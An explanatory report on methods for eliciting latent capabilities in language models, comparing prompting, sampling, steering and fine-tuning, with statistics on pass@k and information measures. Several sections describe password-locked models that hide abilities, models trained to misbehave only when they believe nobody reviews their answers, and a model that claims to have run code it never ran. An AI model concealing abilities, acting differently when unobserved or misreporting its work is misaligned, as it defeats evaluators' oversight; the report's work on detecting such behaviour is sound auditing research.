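# Unlocking a language model's capabilities: changing the weights compared with prompting, sampling and steering

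## What it means to unlock a capability, and the routes available

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece. Its first answer is often a poor guide to what it can do. Rewording the question, trying again or training the model on a few hundred examples may turn failure into success, and developers and safety testers have developed methods for doing this deliberately. Some methods change only how people use the model, while others change the model itself. The choice between them depends largely on whether the model could already do the task, which can be hard to tell.

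One problem in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, is to find the probability that a random subset of the fifteen divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on this problem for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Without further training, the model gave no correct answers in its first 128 attempts, one in the next 128, and one more in another 256. After the researchers trained a copy of the model on solutions written by a much larger one, the copy was right in 49 of 128 attempts.

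The wrong answer that Xu and colleagues print as typical divides by 2^15 − 1, which leaves out the empty subset; the correct denominator is 2^15. They treat this as the only error, but the answer also counts 30,240 favourable subsets when there are 27,904. Either way, Qwen3-8B can in some sense solve the problem but almost never does. What would make it succeed reliably?

The routes to unlocking a capability differ in which part of the system they act on. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the billions of numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The *prompt* is the input text, which contains instructions, the question and perhaps some examples. Software splits this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. The numbers that each layer computes for each token are the *activations*, which depend on the prompt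 and last only while the model runs. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A complete series of draws is a *sampled answer*. Because each draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different answers.

### The routes

*Prompting* changes the input and requires no training. For the divisor problem, one might add a reminder that the empty set is a subset, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or include a few worked examples of similar counting problems (in-context learning). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) notes that results can vary widely with the phrasing and even with the order of the examples.

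*Sampling and selection* means drawing many answers and choosing one. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Best-of-N uses a checker or a scoring model to pick the best of N answers. Voting would not help on the divisor problem, where 510 of 512 answers are wrong, but a checker that could recognise a correct answer would.

*Steering* changes the model's activations while it runs. Usually, researchers run the model on contrasting prompts (truthful and deceptive, say), record the activations at one layer, subtract one set from the other, and average the differences to get a vector v. During generation, they add a multiple of v to the activations of every token at that layer. *FineSteer* (2026) describes this step as replacing the activations h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength.

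*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model further on example answers, written by people or by another model, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. When the examples come from a stronger model, this is called *distillation*. Distillation raised the success rate on the divisor problem from 2 in 512 to 49 in 128. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, and training ran for three rounds of 256 problems. Xu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 addition has about 1.6% as many numbers to train as the full matrix.

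The form of *reinforcement learning* (RL) most relevant here trains the model on its own attempts. A checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the update makes correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The standard algorithms learn only from samples that the current model produces (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). This is a handicap on problems like this one, where a group of sixteen attempts would contain a success to reward only about 6% of the time.

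*Direct editing* also changes the weights, but without long training. Researchers work out a specific change to one or a few weight matrices and apply it. The best-known use is the *knowledge edit*, which is meant to alter one stated fact. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, steering vectors and edited weights on a "parametric continuum", along which information passes from a volatile form to a rigid one. Editing seems a poor fit for the divisor problem because there is no single missing fact to add.

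### Where a change sits, and how somebody found it

Whether a method changes the weights is a separate question from whether it requires training, though discussions of these routes often confuse the two. Ostermann and colleagues sort methods by where they act, with prompting at the input, steering at the activations and fine-tuning at the weights, regardless of how the change was produced.

Training doesn't always change a model's weights. A soft prompt, for example, is a string of vectors, corresponding to no actual words, that sits in front of the input. Researchers find it by the same gradient-based training that fine-tuning uses, but all the model's weights stay frozen. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is similar to steering, but it learns its changes to the activations from examples instead of averaging differences. A person or a program can also optimise an ordinary prompt by scoring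 thousands of wordings on a set of questions and keeping the best. Weights can also change without training. *Transmuting prompts into weights* cites earlier work that converted the effect of a prompt's examples exactly into weights, though only for a simplified kind of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another.

The usual labels blur the distinction between methods that change the weights and methods that don't. Ostermann and colleagues group soft prompts with LoRA under "parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* likewise counts training a soft prompt as a form of fine-tuning. This is sensible when considering the effort behind an attempt, but misleading when asking whether the weights had to change. An *inference-time method*, in the strict sense, is any method that leaves the weights unchanged, however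 much training went into finding it.

When a fine-tuned model outperforms a hand-written prompt, the gain could come from the new weights or from the several hundred labelled examples used in fine-tuning, which the prompt's author never used. Training a soft prompt or steering vector on the same examples would separate the two explanations.

### Counting attempts

The chance p that a single sampled answer is correct is the problem's *pass@1*. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

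pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at the divisor problem succeeds with probability p = 2/512, or about 0.4%, pass@64 is 22% and pass@1,000 is 98%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, so it measures whether a model can produce a correct answer in k attempts and ignores the difficulty of identifying it. Yue and colleagues chose it for that reason. Voting and best-of-N have to select one answer, so they can return a wrong one even when some attempts are correct.

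The exact value of p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warned that putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. The standard remedy is to draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that a random k of the n answers include a correct one. For a batch with one success in 128, it gives a pass@64 of 50%, while the simple formula gives 39%. Both are far from the 22% estimated from all four batches together, because a single success is too little data for a precise estimate. Zero successes are no more conclusive. Xu and colleagues calculate that 0 out of 128 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 2.3%.

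Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average of the values for the individual problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains. Applying the formula to the benchmark's overall accuracy does not work. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), an untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.17% accuracy per attempt on 60 AIME problems and solved 13.33% of them within four attempts. It gave ten correct answers in 240 attempts, spread over eight problems. If every problem had been equally hard, pass@4 would have been about 15.7%.

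The gap between one attempt and many also appears in larger models. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) reports 780 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for each of the thirty AIME 2025 questions. The model did well on most questions but was right only occasionally on some, including numbers 10 and 12.

### Latent, elicited, installed

A *latent capability* is an ability that a model's present weights support but its ordinary outputs do not show. *Eliciting* it means bringing it out by any route. *Installing* a capability means giving the model an ability that its earlier weights did not support. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this creation, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call it teaching. The training method alone does not show whether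 a capability was elicited or installed. Li and Liu point out that supervised fine-tuning can pass on solutions a model would never have found, and that RL may only make existing answers more frequent.

Some cases are easy to classify. One problem in Xu and colleagues' records asks how many marbles are left over when 239, 174 and 83 marbles are combined and divided into piles of ten. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved it in 24 of 128 attempts. In the failed attempt they print, it adds the three numbers to 500 instead of 496. They then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the correct answer, and it solved the marble problem in all 128 attempts. This is elicitation because the training used no outside solutions.

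The divisor problem is harder to classify because the difference between eliciting and installing is one of degree. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in principle it could produce almost any answer. Li and Liu therefore draw the line by what a model can produce in practice under finite budgets for sampling, search and training, which they call its *accessible support*. The untrained Qwen3-8B has about a 4% chance of solving the divisor problem in ten attempts and a 98% chance in a thousand, so distillation looks like installing on the smaller budget and eliciting on the larger one.

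Their account of RL shows why a large improvement proves little by itself. RL commonly penalises the model, with strength β, for drifting from the *base model*, the model as it was before this training. If p0 is the base model's probability for an answer and R is the answer's reward, ideal training gives the answer a probability proportional to p0 · e^(R/β). With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e^(1/β). The divisor problem starts at odds of 1 to 255, and β = 0.18 is enough to make them even. Reweighting alone could therefore raise a success rate from under 0.5% to 50%. Real training may never reach that rate, since it has to find the rare successes first.

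A model given enough attempts can reach a right answer by chance. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), the open model Mathstral-7B reached the right final answer to 68 of 90 AIME problems at least once in 4,096 attempts. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit any given answer within 4,096 tries about 98% of the time and would outscore Mathstral. The paper also cautions that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. With this many attempts, someone has to read the reasoning before concluding that the model has a latent capability.

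Testing with few samples has the opposite problem, because it can miss capabilities the untrained model already has. In *Sharpen Without Search*, a trained model solved 31.67% of the AIME problems within four attempts, compared with 13.33% for the untrained model. The paper concludes that selecting among the untrained model's answers could not have produced this gain. That is true for four answers per problem, but the result doesn't show how many problems the untrained model would have solved in four hundred attempts.

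### Gap recovered, and who needs the distinction

When two methods both help, the natural question is how much of the possible improvement each one delivers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual measure, the *gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (method − weak) / (strong − weak).

In the OpenAI experiments, "weak" was the score of a small model, "strong" the score of a large model trained on correct labels, and "method" the score of the large model trained on the small one's error-prone labels. Other researchers have since used different conditions for "weak" and "strong". *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracies of 11.4% for the weak condition, 16.8% for the method and 19.6% for the strong condition, so the method recovered 5.4/8.2, or 66%, of the gap. An improved method in the same experiment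 scored 21.2%, recovering 120%. The ratio means little without the raw scores, because the "strong" score is only the best that one training run achieved, and with a gap of 8.2 points, each extra point of accuracy adds 12 percentage points to the ratio.

Developers need to tell a latent capability from a missing one because a better prompt or a small change to the weights may be enough to unlock a latent one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the capability is missing, developers have to supply the missing information through training data or a stronger teacher.

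People who evaluate models for dangerous abilities make a serious mistake if they take a failed prompt for a missing ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a set phrase. Without the phrase, such a model looks incapable, even though it was built to have the ability. Abilities can also be hidden without anyone intending it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability may need very little data or computing power to surface, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, whereas teaching a model a new ability is harder, and how hard is more predictable. A model with a latent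 ability and a model that lacks it can score the same on a plain prompt, so telling them apart takes further tests.

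## Testing whether the capability is already in the model

The easiest further test is to run the same prompt many times and check every answer. This requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, but no training or access to the weights. If none of the answers is correct, or the results are ambiguous, a tester can train the model very slightly and see whether the ability appears. The most laborious test is to train the model on datasets of several sizes and calculate how much information it took from the examples.

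### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%. A single success can be enough to show that the model can solve that problem with its current weights, if the answer is hard to guess and the reasoning is sound. Testing whether the model can solve problems of that kind in general requires a set of them.

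If all k attempts fail, the tester learns only an upper limit on the success rate p. The chance of k straight failures is (1 − p)^k, and setting this to 5% gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k. The limit is about 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.1% after about 3,000. Even a 0.1% success rate can matter, because someone with a good checker who can make 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

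The limit also applies only to the prompt and settings used, including the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so all 256 attempts produce the same output.

Guessing can make a model look more capable than it is. The AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so guessing couldn't be ruled out over 4,096 attempts, and the problem is much worse on multiple-choice tests. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time, so a high pass@16 is not evidence of ability on these tests. The average score per attempt is still useful. On 400 such questions, guessing gets about 100 right, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a score of 130 would be good evidence of some ability.

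A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning rather than by guessing. The marble problem asks for the remainder when 239 + 174 + 83 is divided by ten. A model that forgets to carry the 1 from the units column gets 486 instead of 496, and still answers 6. Checking for this means reading the successful attempts, which is tedious but takes only a few minutes when there are two or three.

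Formatting errors can make a model seem to lack a capability it has. Many automatic checkers look for the final answer in a set place, such as a last line beginning with "####", and mark a correct answer as wrong if it appears anywhere else. Base models are especially prone to this because they continue text in any likely way. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". Before recording an inability, a tester should read some of the failures and try a prompt with a few worked examples in the required format.

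### Equal scores, unequal potential

Even a properly scored sampling test measures only what the model produces now. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Two of these checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

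That result alone does not show that the second checkpoint had a latent capability, because the rewards might have taught it something. So the researchers also ran RL with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Training can still help if the prompt draws out useful behaviour and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the questions in the prompts with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and gave random rewards. A checkpoint that began at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. Picking the best run by its accuracy does use information about correct answers, but choosing one run out of 32 conveys at most five bits, far too little to teach arithmetic. The checkpoint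 must therefore have had most of that ability already.

Failed runs are much weaker evidence than successful ones. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The first came from the end of pretraining, and the second from shortly afterwards, when the training data had become more curated and task-focused. When trained on answers the earlier checkpoint had written, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of its 16 runs, but gained only 4.5 percentage points on average. A tester who ran it just once could easily have missed the ability. The earlier checkpoint never got past 9.5% on the same material, although the two models had the same architecture and number of parameters.

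### Very small fine-tuning

Another approach is to train on correct examples but limit how much of the model can change. If a tiny change is enough, most of the capability must already be in the weights that stayed fixed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

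A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about 65 words of plain English. A new skill seems unlikely to fit into so little space, which is evidence that the ability was already in the model. Ten thousand parameters could hold 40 kilobytes, so the 95% result is weaker evidence.

"Up to half" is also the best case. The baseline for the gap is a pretrained model that may not answer in the format the tester wants, so part of the recovery could come from learning that format, which might well take only a handful of parameters. Measuring the gap from a pretrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt would remove much of this doubt.

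*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) applies the storage argument more generally by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task, given access to the model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from pretrained models in mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. In tests of intermediate checkpoints, however, strong performance after pretraining often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, whereas after post-training less than a kilobyte could be enough. A gigabyte program is large enough to contain the ability itself, so its success is not evidence that the model already had that ability.

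Small adapters need the same scrutiny. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest rank possible, on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73–90% of the reasoning-benchmark performance of full fine-tuning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* gives the size of a rank-1 LoRA as 0.03% of the usual number of trainable parameters, which is still about ten million parameters in a 32-billion-parameter model.

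The amount of training data may be the tighter limit. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation*, training on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions made small gains or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out text of the same kind. Apparently they learned what the traces look like without learning to solve more problems. The simplest explanation is that the larger model already had the ability, but larger models may also learn more from each example.

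A tester can also train the model without correct answers. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method that prompts a model with a few examples, feeds its own predictions back in as the next round's examples, and makes the predictions logically consistent with one another. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on these predictions closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. With about 2,000 training examples, the correct labels added almost nothing that the model could not supply itself. With about 30,000, the result no longer held because models trained on correct labels improved faster as the dataset grew, so the larger dataset probably taught the model something.

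### Limited-parameter fine-tuning and its controls

All these results leave open how small "small" has to be, which is hard to answer without a comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a comparison into its test for hidden behaviours, which are things a model does only in contexts an auditor is unlikely to think of.

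The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains a random fraction of the model's trainable parameters on them, usually for 100 steps. In most of the experiments, the trainable parameters are those of a LoRA adapter. Another language model scores how strongly the behaviour shows up on new prompts, and the auditor divides that score by the score reached when training all the trainable parameters. The auditor then repeats the procedure on control models, which should not have the behaviour, and with control behaviours, which the suspect model should not be hiding.

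In a first trial, the researchers made five copies of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. One endorsed flawed reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Each had a control copy that always behaved well. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses to each from every model, but could not distinguish the misbehaving copies from their controls. They could distinguish them in all five pairs by training 5% of the parameters. The gap between the misbehaving copy and its control was usually widest when 3–10% of the parameters could change. With too few trainable parameters, neither copy learned anything, and with too many, the controls learned the behaviour as well.

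The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the LoRA parameters trainable, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for fabricated code execution and 0% for the other two behaviours. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, needed 15–25% of the parameters to match its full-training score, and two control models of about 32 billion parameters could not match theirs with that share. In a separate comparison between behaviours, 5% was enough for Gemma. No single percentage separates behaviours already in the model from those that aren't, so the auditor has to try several and run the controls each time.

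This test detects a tendency rather than an ability. One control behaviour for Gemma, answering English questions in modern Greek, needed at least 25% of the parameters. A few hundred examples cannot have taught Gemma Greek, so the model could already write it but had no tendency to answer English questions in it. Slow learning therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Recommending hard drugs may have been slow to learn because safety training had pushed against it.

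Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. They could tell these models from the original Qwen3-14B using examples related to each behaviour only by topic. But they had selected models that clearly showed their planted behaviour, and they have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The auditor must also suspect a particular behaviour in advance, and the method does not reveal what triggers it.

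### How much the training data had to teach

Limiting the trainable parameters caps how much information training can add. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure, *excess description length* (EDL), that estimates the amount actually added, in bits.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability q, its *loss* on that example is −log2(q) bits. A probability of one quarter means a loss of 2 bits. The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the answer when both sides use the model's predictions as their code. Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to pass a fine-tuned model on to Bob, who has the starting model and the training questions but not the answers. She sends the answers one by one, each encoded with the current model, and after each answer both of them make the same training update. When she finishes, Bob has the same model as Alice, and her message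 has a length of

ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn,

where ℓi is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. Not all of this taught the model something of lasting use. Even the finished model has an average loss L on new questions, so it would need L bits for each answer. Subtracting that part leaves the information that training absorbed:

EDL = (ℓ1 − L) + (ℓ2 − L) + … + (ℓn − L).

Two models could get the same accuracy scores before and after training even though one absorbed 500 times as much information as the other. For example, both could start at chance on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits, and finish at 0.2 bits, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 87%. If the first model's loss stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.2 for good, each of those ten examples contributes 1.8 bits and the rest contribute nothing, so the model absorbed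 18 bits. If the second model's loss falls in a straight line over 10,000 examples, it averages 0.9 bits above the final loss, so the model absorbed about 9,000 bits.

Eliciting a capability can take so little information because the examples only have to identify which of the model's existing abilities the task requires. Eighteen bits are enough to pick one option out of 262,144, but too few to specify a procedure that the model lacks.

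The two cases also look different when a tester repeats the training with datasets of different sizes. The first model absorbs 18 bits however many further examples it sees, so bits per example fall from 0.18 with 100 examples to 0.018 with 1,000. For the second, they rise from 0.009 with 100 examples to 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.9 with 10,000, because the model learns more of the material in each larger run. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as the mark of eliciting and an initial rise as the mark of installing. In their model of a task that consists of K separate concepts, each learnable from one example, bits per example peak at about 1.8 times K examples and then decline. A tester whose smallest dataset is past that peak would see only the decline and could mistake installing for eliciting.

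Shuffling the labels is a useful check. If the answers are random, the loss stays at 2 bits throughout training, the trained model does no better on new questions, and the EDL is zero however long training lasts.

In the most convincing test on real models, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication. They report that a task that had looked like installing a capability then looked like eliciting one, and that the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experiments covered Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, among others. *Bits That Count* extends the measure to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that a single example sometimes unlocks a large share of a model's best performance.

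Learning a format can distort these measurements. Suppose every answer must begin with a set phrase that adds 30 bits to the loss on each of the first three examples. The phrase adds 90 bits to the total, far more than the 18 bits in the first case. In the second case it hides the rise, because the combined loss is 0.91 bits per example with 100 examples, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.91 again with 10,000. Anyone who stopped at 1,000 would see a steep fall and conclude that the model had the ability all along. Counting the loss only on the answer itself, without the set phrase, avoids this problem, as does getting the model used to the format before measuring.

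Some other weaknesses are harder to fix. EDL depends on the training procedure, and a learning rate that is too low will make a latent capability seem to need thousands of examples to teach. EDL is also an average over all the test questions, so a rule that saves one bit on 1% of them changes the average by only a hundredth of a bit. A narrow but dangerous skill could therefore go unnoticed in a broad test set. The framework so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, not RL.

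### When every test fails

None of these tests can show that a capability is absent. Mao and colleagues define a model's *reachability* as the highest expected performance that any of a specified set of training procedures can achieve within a specified budget. Adding a procedure or enlarging the budget can raise that maximum but never lower it. A tester therefore measures a lower bound on what the model can do.

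A model's measured score can be well below its ability even when nobody has hidden anything. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* describes an AI agent that had to learn a judge model's preferences from a limited number of the judge's labels. Better prompting and a handoff method roughly doubled the agent's score at every label budget, so an evaluator who used only the default set-up would have measured about half the score it could reach. Deliberate concealment can make the gap larger. Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models can fail repeatedly on plain prompts because their makers trained them to. After a failure, a tester can report which prompts they tried, how many answers they sampled, and how much data and training they used. An ability that did not appear in those tests may still appear with a better prompt or a longer training run.

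## Prompting: what a prompt can bring out and what it cannot

Whether a better prompt can make a model pass a test it failed depends largely on its pretraining data. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) explains when an ideal model has a prompt that makes it as good as a specialist, and when it may have none.

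### A prompt as evidence about the task

Pretraining text comes from a great many sources, such as recipes, court rulings and computer programs. Genewein and colleagues treat each kind of source as a task, τ. A network that keeps its average prediction error as low as possible across all of them will, in the ideal case, behave like a mixture of predictors, one per task:

P(next token | text so far) = sum over τ of P(next token | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far).

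The last factor is the probability that the text comes from task τ. It starts at the task's share of the pretraining data, and each new token updates it by Bayes' rule. A prompt is more text to update on, so it changes the probabilities of the tasks but not the predictors, which are stored in the weights.

On this account, a suitable prompt always exists if the target is a single task that appeared in the pretraining data, because enough typical text from that task drives the probability of the other tasks towards zero. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks, even if pretraining covered all of them, or if the target needs behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture.

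### The two coins

Coin flips make the mixture problem easy to see, because the ideal predictions are simple to calculate. Suppose pretraining consisted of flips from coins of every bias, all equally common. After h heads and t tails, the ideal model gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). A prompt of a heads and b tails adds to these counts:

P(head) = (h + a + 1)/(h + t + a + b + 2).

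The model's uncertainty about the coin is a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1, and choosing a prompt means choosing a and b.

A long prompt works very well when the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt with 99 heads and 399 tails, the model predicts heads with probability 0.20, and later flips hardly change that. If the prompt can hold only six flips, the closest starting prediction is 0.25, from one head and five tails.

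Now suppose the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and both are equally likely. Before any flip, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.50. One head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the other, so the prediction rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After five heads in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the prediction is about 0.80. More heads can't raise it above 0.80, because neither coin lands heads more often than that.

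| Probability of a head | Before any flip | After 1 head | After 5 heads | After 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two-coin target | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained model, no prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Prompt of 1 head and 1 tail | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

No choice of counts gives the top row, because a Beta distribution of this kind has a single peak and the target needs two. The parameters must be equal to start at 0.50. Reaching 0.68 after one head would require each to be 0.89, which gives 0.87 after five heads. Reaching 0.80 after five heads would require each to be 1.67, which gives only 0.62 after one.

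Genewein and colleagues ran this experiment on two small networks: a transformer (the layered design behind today's language models) with a single attention layer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. They tried four kinds of prefix and up to five kinds of weight change on each. One kind of prefix was a soft prompt, which uses trained vectors in place of tokens. For the single coin of bias 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors produced optimal predictions, while none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts did. For the two-coin target, soft prompts improved on the unprompted model but never reached the optimum, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Training all the weights reached it, as did LoRA on the transformer.

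The result depends on the pretraining data as well as on prompting. If the model had been pretrained on only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that reads its prompt as a program specifying a mixture of coins, so a prompt can give it any mixture. They call the construction artificial, but a language model is closer to it than the coin networks are. A user can write that a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and a model that can do the arithmetic can answer that the chance of heads after one head is 0.68.

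Novelty is harder to define. A bias of 0.2137 that never came up in pretraining doesn't count as a new task, because pretraining included similar biases above and below it. Nobody can list the pretraining tasks of a large language model, so it is often unclear whether a target task is new.

### Soft prompts and the attention argument

Before a language model processes a token, the software looks up a vector for it. A written prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens, while a soft prompt can use any vectors. Prefix-tuning supplies trained vectors at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that training vectors only at the input did significantly worse, and that longer prefixes helped only up to about 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text.

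All of these methods share a structural limit, which Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work*, derived from the attention mechanism. At each layer, a token divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in shares that add up to 1. A prefix takes a share a for itself and scales all the others down by 1 − a. If three words had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention and the prefix takes half, they are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratios have not changed. For a prefix of one vector, the layer's output becomes

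new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × v,

where v is a fixed vector set by the prefix. This resembles steering, except that the strength a varies with the input. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that decide which words get attention in the first place.

Petrov and colleagues tested the implications with small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Its accuracy at sorting into descending order was 85% after full fine-tuning on that task, but 0% with a one-vector prefix. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

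The prefix did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model, trained on a mixture of four tasks (sort up, sort down, add one, add two) without being told which applied, scored 22–25% on each. A prefix of one vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of twelve vectors reached 93% accuracy on sorting up and then adding one, a combination the model had never seen. The prefix reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, a task not built from the four trained ones. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain this failure, because in a four-layer version, a rank-1 LoRA of the same size as the prefix scored 92% on the counting task, while the prefix scored 0%.

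These are toy models, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge, and the attention argument weakens with depth. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the theorem but limits it to a single layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes the input to higher ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly changed attention in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed it more. Prefix-tuning still performed badly, so the paper concludes that rigid attention is not the reason. Petrov and colleagues had allowed for effects on later layers, but they argue that fine-tuning still has more freedom there, since it can change how a layer scores each pair of tokens. They also suggest that when a prefix fails, the model probably lacks a key skill, but if prefixes also fail for other reasons, a failure is much weaker evidence of that.

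### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Several theorems seem to contradict the idea that prompting is limited. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any accuracy.

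These theorems show only that a suitable set of weights exists, and the 2024 paper states that its "pretrained" weights are constructed rather than trained. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) give an example of such a construction in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. They round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite list of possible functions, then build a transformer that contains the whole list and use the prompt as an index into it. In this report's terms, all of those abilities are latent in the weights, and the prompt only elicits one of them.

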